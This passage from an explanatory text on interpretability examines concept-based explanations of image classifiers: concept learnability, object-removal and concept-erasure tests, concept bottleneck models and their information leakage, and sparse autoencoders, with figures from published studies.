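Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. This is doubtful if the network can recognise bathrooms better than it can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two using average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain something above those that don't. They adjusted it so that rare and common concepts were comparable. The table gives three of the ten scenes they examined, with the five concepts that counted most in each explanation:

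| Scene | Score for the scene | Scores for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Each of the ten explanations included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. Over the whole vocabulary, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The gap was wider on a standard set of bird photographs, with 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

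The comparison somewhat favours the scenes because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept scores come from a simple linear model applied to the features of a network trained for something else. Switching to features from a scene-trained network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained to recognise concepts such as toilets either.

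A label can also be easier to get right than any of the clues behind it. If five independent clues each point to the right label 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from weak evidence of five fixtures, none of which it detects well. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat being easy to learn as a necessary condition for a correct explanation and advise using only concepts that are easier than the label. That rule would throw out some true explanations, but the gap in the bird data is wide enough to cast doubt on many explanations that list attributes. (The same paper reports a study of how many concepts people can handle, which led to an upper limit of 32.)

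### Reading, correlation and dependence

A score that links the concept "water" to the label "mallard" may be making any of these claims:

- Water can be read from the network. Given the network's internal numbers, a simple model can tell which photographs contain water.
- Water correlates with the label. The photographs that the classifier labels "mallard" contain water more often than the others do.
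- The label depends on water. If the water were gone, the classifier would no longer answer "mallard".

Water can be readable from the network and correlated with the label even if the label does not depend on it. Suppose the bird classifier recognises male mallards by their green heads alone, and 90% of its mallard photographs happen to show a pond. The network may also carry a signal for water because it helps to identify terns. Water is then both readable and correlated with the label "mallard", but the classifier would still give that label to a male mallard on a lawn.

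Network Dissection supports only the claim that a concept can be read from a network's activations, and so does a TCAV direction that detects its concept well. The weighted sums fitted to hockey arenas and cornfields show correlation. A TCAV score comes closer to showing that the network's output depends on the concept, because the slope describes how the output would respond to a change in the activations. But the slope describes only a tiny change, and the direction of that change may represent more than the named concept.

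CAVLI, a method from *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025), is another indirect test. It finds the parts of a photograph that best match a concept such as "grassland" and the parts that contributed most to the label "cow", then measures how much the two overlap. A large overlap is a good reason to suspect that the network relies on grass, but the network may instead be responding to anything green in the lower half of the picture.

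To test directly whether a classifier depends on a concept, an engineer has to remove the concept and run the classifier again. Two methods from 2026 do this, one by editing the photograph and the other by editing the network's internal numbers.

### Removing objects from the photograph

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, test a classifier without access to its inner workings. A language model that accepts images lists what it sees in a photograph, such as "eye", "beak" and "feathers". A second program marks the pixels that belong to each item. A third removes one item at a time and fills the gap with plausible background, and the classifier then runs on the edited picture:

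effect = confidence in the original label before removal − confidence after removal

If confidence in "song sparrow" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the breast is removed, the effect of the breast is 0.6. The method uses no fixed vocabulary or labelled probe dataset. It drops any concept that the second program cannot mark, so it would probably miss the sepia tone that caused problems for LIME.

With a standard network called ResNet50, removing a concept found by OCCAM cut the classifier's confidence by 47% on average. Removing the most influential concept in each photograph cut it by 94%. The figures for CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals, were 44% and 84%. OCCAM found removable concepts in 99.6% of the photographs, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

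Larger drops don't necessarily mean better explanations, because a method can produce them by removing more of the picture. In one published example for a class of parrots, the average drop was very large for "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage" and very small for "beak" and "eye". A language model summarised this as reliance on "high-level category cues". But removing the "parrot" removes the whole bird, which no classifier could then recognise. The small drop for "beak" is more informative, though it may only mean that the classifier could recognise the parrot from the rest of the bird.

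In another experiment, Russo and colleagues corrected for the size of the removed region. They found the three most influential concepts for each of five classifiers that match images with text, and removed them in stages. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23% after the first removal, then to 11% and 7%. For volleyball photographs, all the classifiers were sensitive to the players' hair, which someone would not have guessed from the label alone. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the image.

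The filled-in background could also affect the classifier. Russo and colleagues compared the edited and original photographs with a standard statistical measure and found a negligible difference, but the measure compares whole collections, so it can miss a clumsy edit in a particular photograph. Even a perfect edit removes everything in the region at once. If the classifier's confidence falls when a robin's red breast is removed, the cause may be the loss of its colour, shape or texture, and the name "red breast" doesn't distinguish between them.

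OCCAM stores each result in an ontology that links the class, the photograph, the concept and the measured effect. An engineer can then query it for the average effect of removing water from all photographs labelled "mallard". Unlike the ontologies in Trepan Reloaded, which people wrote in advance, this one records what happened when the program edited photographs, so an unexpected entry may reveal something new about the classifier.

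A language model wrote reports on five classes from these results, and thirty people recruited online rated the reports out of 5. The reports scored 4.55 when the model received the results as ordinary text, 4.33 when it received them as a structured list, and 4.70 when it queried the ontology for them. The raters judged only how well each report fitted a set of photographs, and Russo and colleagues do not present this as a formal user study.

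### Sets of concepts that keep or change a label

Removing concepts one at a time can miss relevant concepts when others can take their place. Suppose a classifier answers "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both sea and a hull, and a photograph contains all three. Removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged, so each would seem irrelevant. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of concepts instead.

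An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when all the others are removed, and that contains no smaller set that is also enough. The ship photograph has two, {harbour} and {sea, hull}. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose removal changes the label, and that contains no smaller set whose removal would also change it. The photograph has two of these as well, {harbour, sea} and {harbour, hull}.

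The method erases concepts from a layer inside the network without changing the photograph. It finds a direction for each concept by passing dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour", through CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and averaging the results. A linear formula translates the classifier's internal numbers into CLIP's. The program erases the chosen concepts there, and another formula translates the result back so that the rest of the classifier can produce a label. No one has to mark concepts in photographs, but the explanation depends on what CLIP associates with each word and on the two translations.

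With 200 concepts there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to try. Canizales and colleagues simplify the search by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original label. If that is true, they can check whether a set keeps the label by running the classifier once with all the other concepts erased, because restoring any of them would not change the label.

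The assumption that a set of concepts is sufficient whatever else is present often fails. Canizales and colleagues took sets that kept the label, restored up to ten other concepts at random, and checked the label after each one. It stayed the same in between 52.5% and 99.1% of checks, depending on the classifier and the label. The lowest figure was for satellite pictures of rivers that a classifier had mistaken for crops.

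Contrastive explanations are safer because the program has checked that erasing the set of concepts changes the label. Canizales and colleagues prove that their simplified definition is equivalent to the full one even when the assumption fails. But one of their search programs shrinks a large set by trying to drop one concept at a time. Without the assumption, it can stop too early and miss a smaller set that would also change the label.

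They tested five classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. In each of the four cases they report most fully, at least one way of erasing concepts needed no more than five sets of concepts to cover all the images. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets. These figures exclude any image for which even the full vocabulary did not count as an explanation.

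Good coverage is also easier to reach when each image has many explanations. For photographs that one network correctly labelled "car", one of the search programs found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. A user who sees only one will learn something true about the erasure test but may think it is the only reason. Someone has to choose which to show, much as lenders choose which reasons to put on a refusal notice.

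Some of the most common sets are very odd. For one classifier, "coal" alone was enough to keep the label "annual crop", and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} was enough to keep "ship". The classifier may use a strange cue, or the direction called "coal" may represent something else, such as dark soil. The erasure test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it removes the same direction whatever it is called.

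### Whether erasing one concept damages others

Concepts often have overlapping directions, which makes it hard to erase one concept without affecting the others. For example, suppose "beak" has the direction (1, 0), "feathers" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the network represents a photograph as (2, 1). The photograph's beak score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and its feathers score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

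The simplest way to erase "beak" is to set the first number to zero, which gives (0, 1). But this also lowers the feathers score from 2 to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues propose making the smallest change that erases the chosen concepts and keeps the scores of all the others in the vocabulary. In this example, their method gives (0, 2.5), so the beak score is 0 and the feathers score is still 2. However, the second number has risen from 1 to 2.5. A real network's training may not have included any such combination, so its output may be as arbitrary as a loan classifier's output for an impossible applicant.

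Canizales and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones. LEACE uses examples with and without a concept to compute a change to the network's internal numbers that prevents any linear model from detecting the concept. SPLiCE rewrites the internal numbers as a sum of a few concept directions and then deletes the unwanted ones. For one type of network, this rewriting often changed the label before any concept was deleted, so they dropped SPLiCE from those tests.

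The guarantee that other scores stay the same applies only inside CLIP, and the numbers must still be mapped back to the classifier. To check the result there, Canizales and colleagues trained separate detectors on the classifier's own numbers. Erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel detector's score only from 0.92 to 0.79, and erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84. Erasing "ears" therefore had more than half as much effect on the wheel detector as erasing "wheels" did.

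Some of this damage may come from translation rather than erasure. In another check, translating from the network VGG19 to CLIP and back without erasing anything lowered the score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. The same round trip from ResNet18 lowered it from 0.77 to 0.65. These checks used a few concepts and hand-picked photographs, so they can't show how large the problem usually is. They are still a reason to run the translation first with nothing erased. If the label changes even then, no later change can be attributed to erasing a concept.

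### Checking whether a concept's score follows the evidence

All these methods need a way to detect whether a concept is present, and the detection can also be wrong. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to audit it. The study used 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts that eye doctors look for: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, and from a model that answers questions about pictures.

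The audit works much like LIME, but it explains each concept's score instead of a predicted class. It divides each photograph into about seven regions, blacks out 50 combinations of them, and fits a surrogate to the changes in the score. The surrogate accounted for about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% for the question-answering model. These percentages measure how predictable the scores are, not whether the scores are correct. A "lesion" score would be easy to predict even if it depended entirely on a label in the corner of the photograph.

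A better test is whether a score changes most when the black patches cover the concept. The question-answering model did well on blood vessels, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71 in the four collections of photographs, but its correlations for lesions were only 0.18 to 0.45. MedSAM did better on lesions, at 0.41 to 0.62, but Mollapour and colleagues counted only three of its twelve correlations as statistically significant. A program that is reliable for one concept may not be reliable for another, so engineers have to check each concept separately.

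Mollapour and colleagues also added an irrelevant mark, either a date or a hospital logo, to the eye photographs. They measured how similar the explanations were before and after, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For MedSAM's optic disc, adding a date hardly changed the explanations, with similarities of 0.96 to 0.98. For its blood vessels, adding a logo reduced the similarity to between 0.25 and 0.43.

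These figures are only a first indication because they come from ten photographs from each collection, and black patches look nothing like natural variation in a retina. The audit also covers only the concept scores, not diagnosis. A "lesion" score could track the lesions perfectly even if a classifier that makes the diagnosis did not use them.

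## Classifiers that must decide through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older design in which a network first scores a fixed list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. If a bird classifier of this kind outputs "song sparrow", a user can read its scores for "streaked breast" and "brown crown" to see why, and can change one to see whether the label changes.

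### From photograph to concepts to label

The model has two parts. One part, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and the other, f, turns those scores into a label y:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

To build such a model, an engineer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match its concept. The training examples must be labeled with concepts as well as classes, but the trained model takes only the photograph as input.

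Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One was grading the severity of knee arthritis in X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other was naming the species of bird in 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird attribute labels were unreliable, so the researchers replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as having black wings.

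They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the photographs, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising label error + λ × concept error.

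The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with concept names attached to one of its layers.

| Training | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

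The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy because it can adjust the concept scores to get more labels right. These adjustments can also add information to the scores that is unrelated to the concepts.

### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has scored a flaw in the image as a bone spur, she can correct the score, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the true values from the data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because the simulation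 assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

A correction changes only a number in the model, not the patient's condition. Swelling, for example, may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

Choosing the new number is not simple in the sequential and joint bird models, because a score can take any value and complete certainty that an attribute is present corresponds to infinity. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When a user clicks "wing bars: yes", the program enters the 95th-percentile score without showing it to her.

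### Why the explanation looks certain to be faithful

With an ordinary classifier, an engineer must find out after training whether the label depends on a concept. In a bottleneck model, the photograph can affect the label only through the concept scores. If f is a weighted sum, its weights also show how much each score counted. The scores are also more accurate than those an engineer can extract from an ordinary classifier after training. When Koh and colleagues fitted a simple model to the internal activations of an ordinary bird network, it got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models.

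Another experiment suggested that using concepts also makes a model rely less on shortcuts such as the background. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50% of the time. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the background is a poor guide to it. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of the attributes wrong in this test, twice as many as with ordinary photographs, so some of their concept scores probably still depended on the background.

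The design guarantees that the label depends on the score called "wing bars", but that score may also depend on things other than wing bars.

### What a score of 0.71 can carry

Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two equally common species that both always have wing bars, the pale stripes across a folded wing. Knowing that a bird has wing bars leaves the chance of each species at 50%, so the concept carries 0 bits of information about the species. But the network outputs a score for wing bars, not a yes or no. If it gives every photograph of the first species 0.62 and every photograph of the second 0.71, a threshold of 0.66 separates them. The score then carries 1 bit of information, enough to identify the species.

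The user reads "wing bars present" at both scores, 0.62 and 0.71. This is true of the bird, and the model's accuracy on wing bars is 100%. But the label depends on the difference between the two scores, which no named concept explains and which could reflect the shape of the beak or the colour of the sky.

Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it, because changing a score by a few hundredths hardly affects the concept error but can greatly improve the label prediction. Sequential training also allows it, because the scores may happen to differ slightly between species and f can learn to use the difference.

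In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues describe how leakage could harm a cancer patient. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

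### Three definitions that can disagree

Most definitions of leakage use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the information gain that Trepan uses: how far knowing a lowers the entropy of b. Parisini and colleagues compare what a score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

concept–task leakage = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

For the wing bars this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. They average this value over all the concepts. A companion measure covers leakage between concepts, such as a "wing bars" score that carries more information about streaked breasts than the actual presence of wing bars does.

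Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

leakage = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true concepts and scores)

This gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the wing bars. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then compare how well the two predict the label.

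Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use accuracy instead of information:

leakage = max(0, model's accuracy − best accuracy achievable from the true concepts)

Nobody can do better than 50% from wing bars alone, and the model scores 100%, so the surplus is 50 percentage points.

The definitions agree about the wing bars but not in every case. In one of Parisini and colleagues' artificial tests, the label is "yes" whenever at least one of two concepts is present. The true concepts fully determine the label, so scores cannot add information or raise the best possible accuracy, and the measures from Makonnen and Kalampalikis would both give zero. Yet with λ at 0.01, the score for one concept followed the label more closely than it followed the concept. The comparison for each concept detects this, but it also gives zero when a score loses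 as much information through mistakes as it gains through leakage.

### Evidence from trained models

Doubts about bottleneck models appeared within a year. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied interpretability methods to the concept scores and reported that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods have their own problems, so this evidence is not conclusive. But the finding is plausible because the bird data uses a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. If every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph that hides them, a network can do well by recognising the crow first and then filling in the attributes crows have.

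Mahinpei and colleagues reported in the same year that label predictions could rely on concepts irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues also cite them as finding that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training.

In 2025 Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in models for three kinds of artificial data, the bird photographs, and a set of skin lesions. Their clearest case is a pair of models that classified computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Both models got essentially every concept and label right, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The researchers then replaced each score with its true value, 0 or 1. Since the concepts were already right, this only rounded the scores. The model trained with λ at 0.1 kept its 100% accuracy, while the one trained with λ at 0.01 fell to about 33%.

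Their measure of concept–task leakage was higher for the second model. Across eight versions of the data, the measure's correlation with the damage from replacing all the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is a useful but imperfect warning.

Parisini and colleagues then looked for causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values sometimes increased it again or prevented the model from learning the task. Removing some of the concepts that the label depended on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Engineers often make f a weighted sum so that people can read it, but many labels depend on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express. This mismatch increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, so a readable f can move complexity into the concept scores, where people cannot read it.

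Leakage is greatest in models that give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, as Hill and colleagues' starting classifier did. Parisini and colleagues found that the label accuracy of these concept embedding models followed how much information the lists contained about the label, not the accuracy of the concepts. They also cite an earlier finding that, on the bird data, removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy almost unchanged. This suggests that the label probably does not depend much on what the concept names describe.

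Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could build in 30 different amounts of leakage. In nearly every setting, their estimates fell as the true amount fell. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, and the results varied with the kind of classifier used for the estimate. They made only preliminary checks on trained bottleneck models.

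### Concept labels from a vision-language model

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many newer bottleneck models get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a system trained on pictures and text together. CLIP, which supplied the training signal for HIL-CBM, scores how well a photograph matches a phrase such as "striped wing". Other systems output yes or no for each concept and mark where it appears. Labels produced this way can be wrong before the bottleneck model starts training.

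In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three designs of this kind on three datasets. They gave each design the same concepts that human annotators had used, so a poor choice of concepts could not explain poor results. The vision-language models' labels sometimes differed considerably from the human ones. In many cases the bottleneck models still predicted the right class from low-quality concepts. Accurate concepts did not reliably score well on other measures, including leakage.

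To detect leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts from least to most related to the label. They predict the label from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on, once with the concepts' true values and once with the model's scores for them. Suppose the task is to tell male from female celebrities, and being young is almost unrelated to the answer. If the model's "young" score predicts the answer well, it must contain other information, such as the name of a basketball team in the picture.

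Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more basic fault. Bottleneck models given random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts still correctly classified more than 85% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Terms from Roman law also worked.

The cause is simple algebra. Many of these models compute the concept scores as weighted sums of a photograph's features, then compute the label scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. Two such steps are equivalent to one:

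label scores = W_f × (W_c × features) = (W_f × W_c) × features

Suppose a photograph has two features, u and v, and the best score for "song sparrow" is 3u + v. If "streaked" is u + v and "brown" is u − v, the model can compute

2 × streaked + 1 × brown = 2(u + v) + (u − v) = 3u + v

If an engineer replaces these concepts with two nonsense strings whose scores are u and 2u + v, the model can add the scores and still get 3u + v. Every photograph gets the same label as before, but the explanation now consists of "hboxpfschan" and "yeoxs". A user would notice that something was wrong, but would be less likely to notice if the engineer had picked two ordinary words about birds at random, because the explanation would look sensible and the labels would still be right. The substitution works if the list has enough concepts to preserve the useful features, so long lists are especially suspect.

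Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step when calculating the concept scores, which stops the two stages from merging into one. They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. CLIP or a similar model scores every concept for each photograph, and the entropy of the scores shows whether a few concepts stand out. Relevant lists should give low entropy, because only a few of their concepts apply to any given photograph.

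The non-linear step solves the algebraic problem but does not prevent leakage, which Parisini and colleagues measured in networks that were also non-linear. Tapli and colleagues' recommendation to compare relevant and irrelevant concepts is useful for any design, because if accuracy stays the same when nonsense replaces the concepts, their names do not explain the classifier's decisions.

### Rounding the scores to yes or no

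The most direct remedy is to round every concept score before passing it to f. The scores 0.62 and 0.71 both become "present", so the model can only guess between the two species. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is the highest accuracy possible from wing bars alone.

Kalampalikis and colleagues report a similar drop on pictures of clothing. Their eight concepts include "tops" but none that separates T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a classifier using only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 91.19%, while two designs with yes-or-no concepts reached 52.25% and 57.68%.

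Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say that models with binary concepts and independent training cannot leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that binary concepts still leak, though less. Different definitions of leakage may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the network misses the wing bars in 30% of photographs of the first species and in none of the second. The rounded output then carries about 0.17 bits about the species, since "absent" always means the first one. This information is present however f is trained, but f can learn to rely on it only by training on the network's outputs, because the pattern doesn't appear in the true concepts.

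### Penalising extra information

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue that the usual training has a missing half. It rewards a score for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. They add a third term:

loss = label error + β × concept error + γ × (score − target)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training therefore pulls the scores for both wing-barred species towards 3 and shrinks the gap between them. It also adds random noise to the scores, which makes a small remaining gap hard to use.

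To test the method, the researchers left some facts out of the list of concepts and measured how much the scores revealed about them. The figures for leaked information give the share of uncertainty about the omitted facts that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts would:

| Data | Leaked information, ordinary bottleneck | Leaked information, strictest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Label accuracy, strictest penalty |
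|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first row, the label is an object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck model still got nearly every shape right, so most of its success came from information not covered by the named concepts. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed very little. The penalty reduced concept accuracy on bird attributes only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

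Almudévar and colleagues say that the lower label accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on unnamed information. A hospital may disagree if that information was helping patients. Adding more concepts to the list would improve accuracy while also reducing reliance on unnamed information. Parisini and colleagues advise engineers to start by predicting the label from the true concepts. If even a flexible model does badly, the list is probably incomplete, and if nobody can supply more concepts, the task does not suit this approach.

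### Prescribing which concepts may affect which labels

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the connections instead of the scores. An expert draws a graph of the permitted connections, in which "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes", and the program removes the rest. On the clothing pictures, this cut accuracy from 91.19% to 57.10%, just under the 60% that the concepts can justify.

They then removed parts of the design to see which one was responsible. With only the links between concepts and labels, accuracy was about 57%. With only the links among concepts, it stayed at 90.28%, but fell to 67.60% when the model also treated certain concepts as mutually exclusive. Most of the drop therefore came from restricting what each label can depend on. The model could still have had some leakage. In principle, different values of the single "tops" score could separate shirts from pullovers,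 and a measure based on surplus accuracy would miss any leakage that left accuracy below 60%.

The method works only if someone can draw the graph. It was also less accurate on the bird data, where it identified the species correctly 71.13% of the time, compared with 73.76% for the ordinary bottleneck.

To recover the lost accuracy, Kalampalikis and colleagues can add a side channel, a second route from the photograph to the label that bypasses the concepts. This raised accuracy on the clothing pictures to 92.43%. During training, the program switches the side channel off at random, which pushes the model to use the concepts where they suffice. A Shapley calculation then estimates how much the concepts and the side channel each contribute. The researchers want the concepts to contribute more than half.

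A side channel keeps the unnamed information out of the concept scores and lets the engineer report how much the model relies on it, though the information is no easier to read. Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the side channel may carry its own version of a concept, so when a user corrects "wing bars", the old value may still influence the label through the side channel.

### The case for tolerating some leakage

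Debole and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether leakage is always worth removing, since in some settings it has made models respond better to corrections. Parisini and colleagues think some leakage is often unavoidable when scores are graded. They think it may be acceptable in some uses if λ is high, because the model may then rely mainly on the concepts. Leakage between concepts can also compensate for a wrong score. If the "wing bars" score carries some information about "streaked breast", the model may still get the species right when its "streaked breast" score is wrong.

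Some apparent leakage may be information about the concept itself. Perhaps the second species scored 0.71 because its wing bars are bolder. The extra information would then describe wing bars, in more detail than a yes-or-no label can record, but all three definitions would still count it as leakage. In that case, adding "bold wing bars" to the list would be better than rounding the score, which would discard something a birdwatcher could use.

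How much leakage is tolerable depends on what the classifier is used for. Someone who only wants the bird's name loses nothing if the scores carry extra information. Leakage matters more to a doctor who wants to check the reasons for a decision or change one of them.

The claim that leakage helps with corrections also needs qualification. A concept embedding model stores two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the list that matches the truth. Training usually includes such corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that in the bird data and one artificial dataset, the list that matched the truth carried more information about the label than the other list. Selecting it therefore provides information about the label beyond the fact that the bird has wing bars, and part of the improvement in accuracy comes from this extra information,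 which the user cannot see.

### When a true correction produces a wrong label

Suppose a user looks at a bird from one of the two wing-barred species and confirms that the bars are there. The program sets the score to 1, which is above the cut at 0.66, so the model predicts the second species. The same happens for every bird she checks, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though every correction was true.

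Several experiments found that correcting concepts can increase a model's errors. In one of Koh and colleagues' joint models for knees, trained with λ at 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Kalampalikis and colleagues' ordinary bottleneck model for clothing became less accurate as they corrected more concepts, ending at about 60% accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary bottleneck model's errors. Their own models, with a low or medium penalty on extra information, gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected. On the animal data, where little information had leaked, all the methods responded to corrections in nearly the same way, which supports leakage as the explanation.

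Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to corrections as a sure sign of leakage. When a user corrects only some of the concepts, however, a label can become wrong without any leakage, because two mistakes may have cancelled each other out. Suppose a model answers "song sparrow" whenever

streaked breast − pale eyebrow ≥ 0

with each concept scored 1 or 0. A photograph shows a song sparrow with both features, and the model misses both. The sum is 0 − 0 = 0, so the label is right. If the user corrects only the eyebrow, the sum becomes 0 − 1 = −1 and the label is wrong. Correcting the breast as well brings it back to 0. This can happen even with rounded scores. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests on birds, a design with yes-or-no concepts also lost accuracy after some corrections.

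Few users will check 112 attributes, so most real corrections will be partial. Before anyone uses the model, an engineer can estimate the risk from leakage by taking photographs whose concepts the model already scores correctly and replacing each score with the standard value for "present" or "absent". If many predicted labels change, the model was relying on differences between scores within "present" or "absent" that the user never sees.

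## Explanations whose words come from a language model

The builders of a concept bottleneck model usually choose its concepts before training. Engineers can instead take a finished network, use a program to find the patterns it already responds to, and have a second model name them. They can also have a language model classify the inputs and ask it for its reasons. Both approaches avoid labelling thousands of photographs with concepts, and neither limits the explanation to a fixed list. But a language model can write a convincing explanation without any information about what the classifier did.

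### Finding units with a sparse autoencoder

Single units in a network are often hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. A common theory is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these directions. It takes the numbers in one layer, a, rewrites them as a much longer list of activations, f, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list:

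f = max(0, W × a + b)

â = V × f + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the activations in f)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises activity, so most activations are zero for any given input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Each unit's column in V is the direction that the unit adds to the rebuilt numbers when it is active.

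The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so its units have numbers but no names. To label a unit, an engineer usually collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model looks for what they have in common. If the ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show ponds, the label will probably be "pond". CLIP-Dissect, a program that names units in image networks, instead uses CLIP to score how well each photograph matches each of many common words. It then picks the word whose scores across the photographs are most similar to the unit's activations.

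A bottleneck model can then use the named units as its concepts. Sukrut Rao and colleagues introduced such models in 2024 and called them discover-then-name models. A sparse autoencoder finds units in CLIP, a program gives each unit the word that CLIP places closest to its direction, and a weighted sum of the units predicts the class. The vocabulary therefore comes from what the network represents. However, a model could still be accurate if its units had the wrong names, as the models with nonsense concepts showed.

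### Contributions that add up exactly

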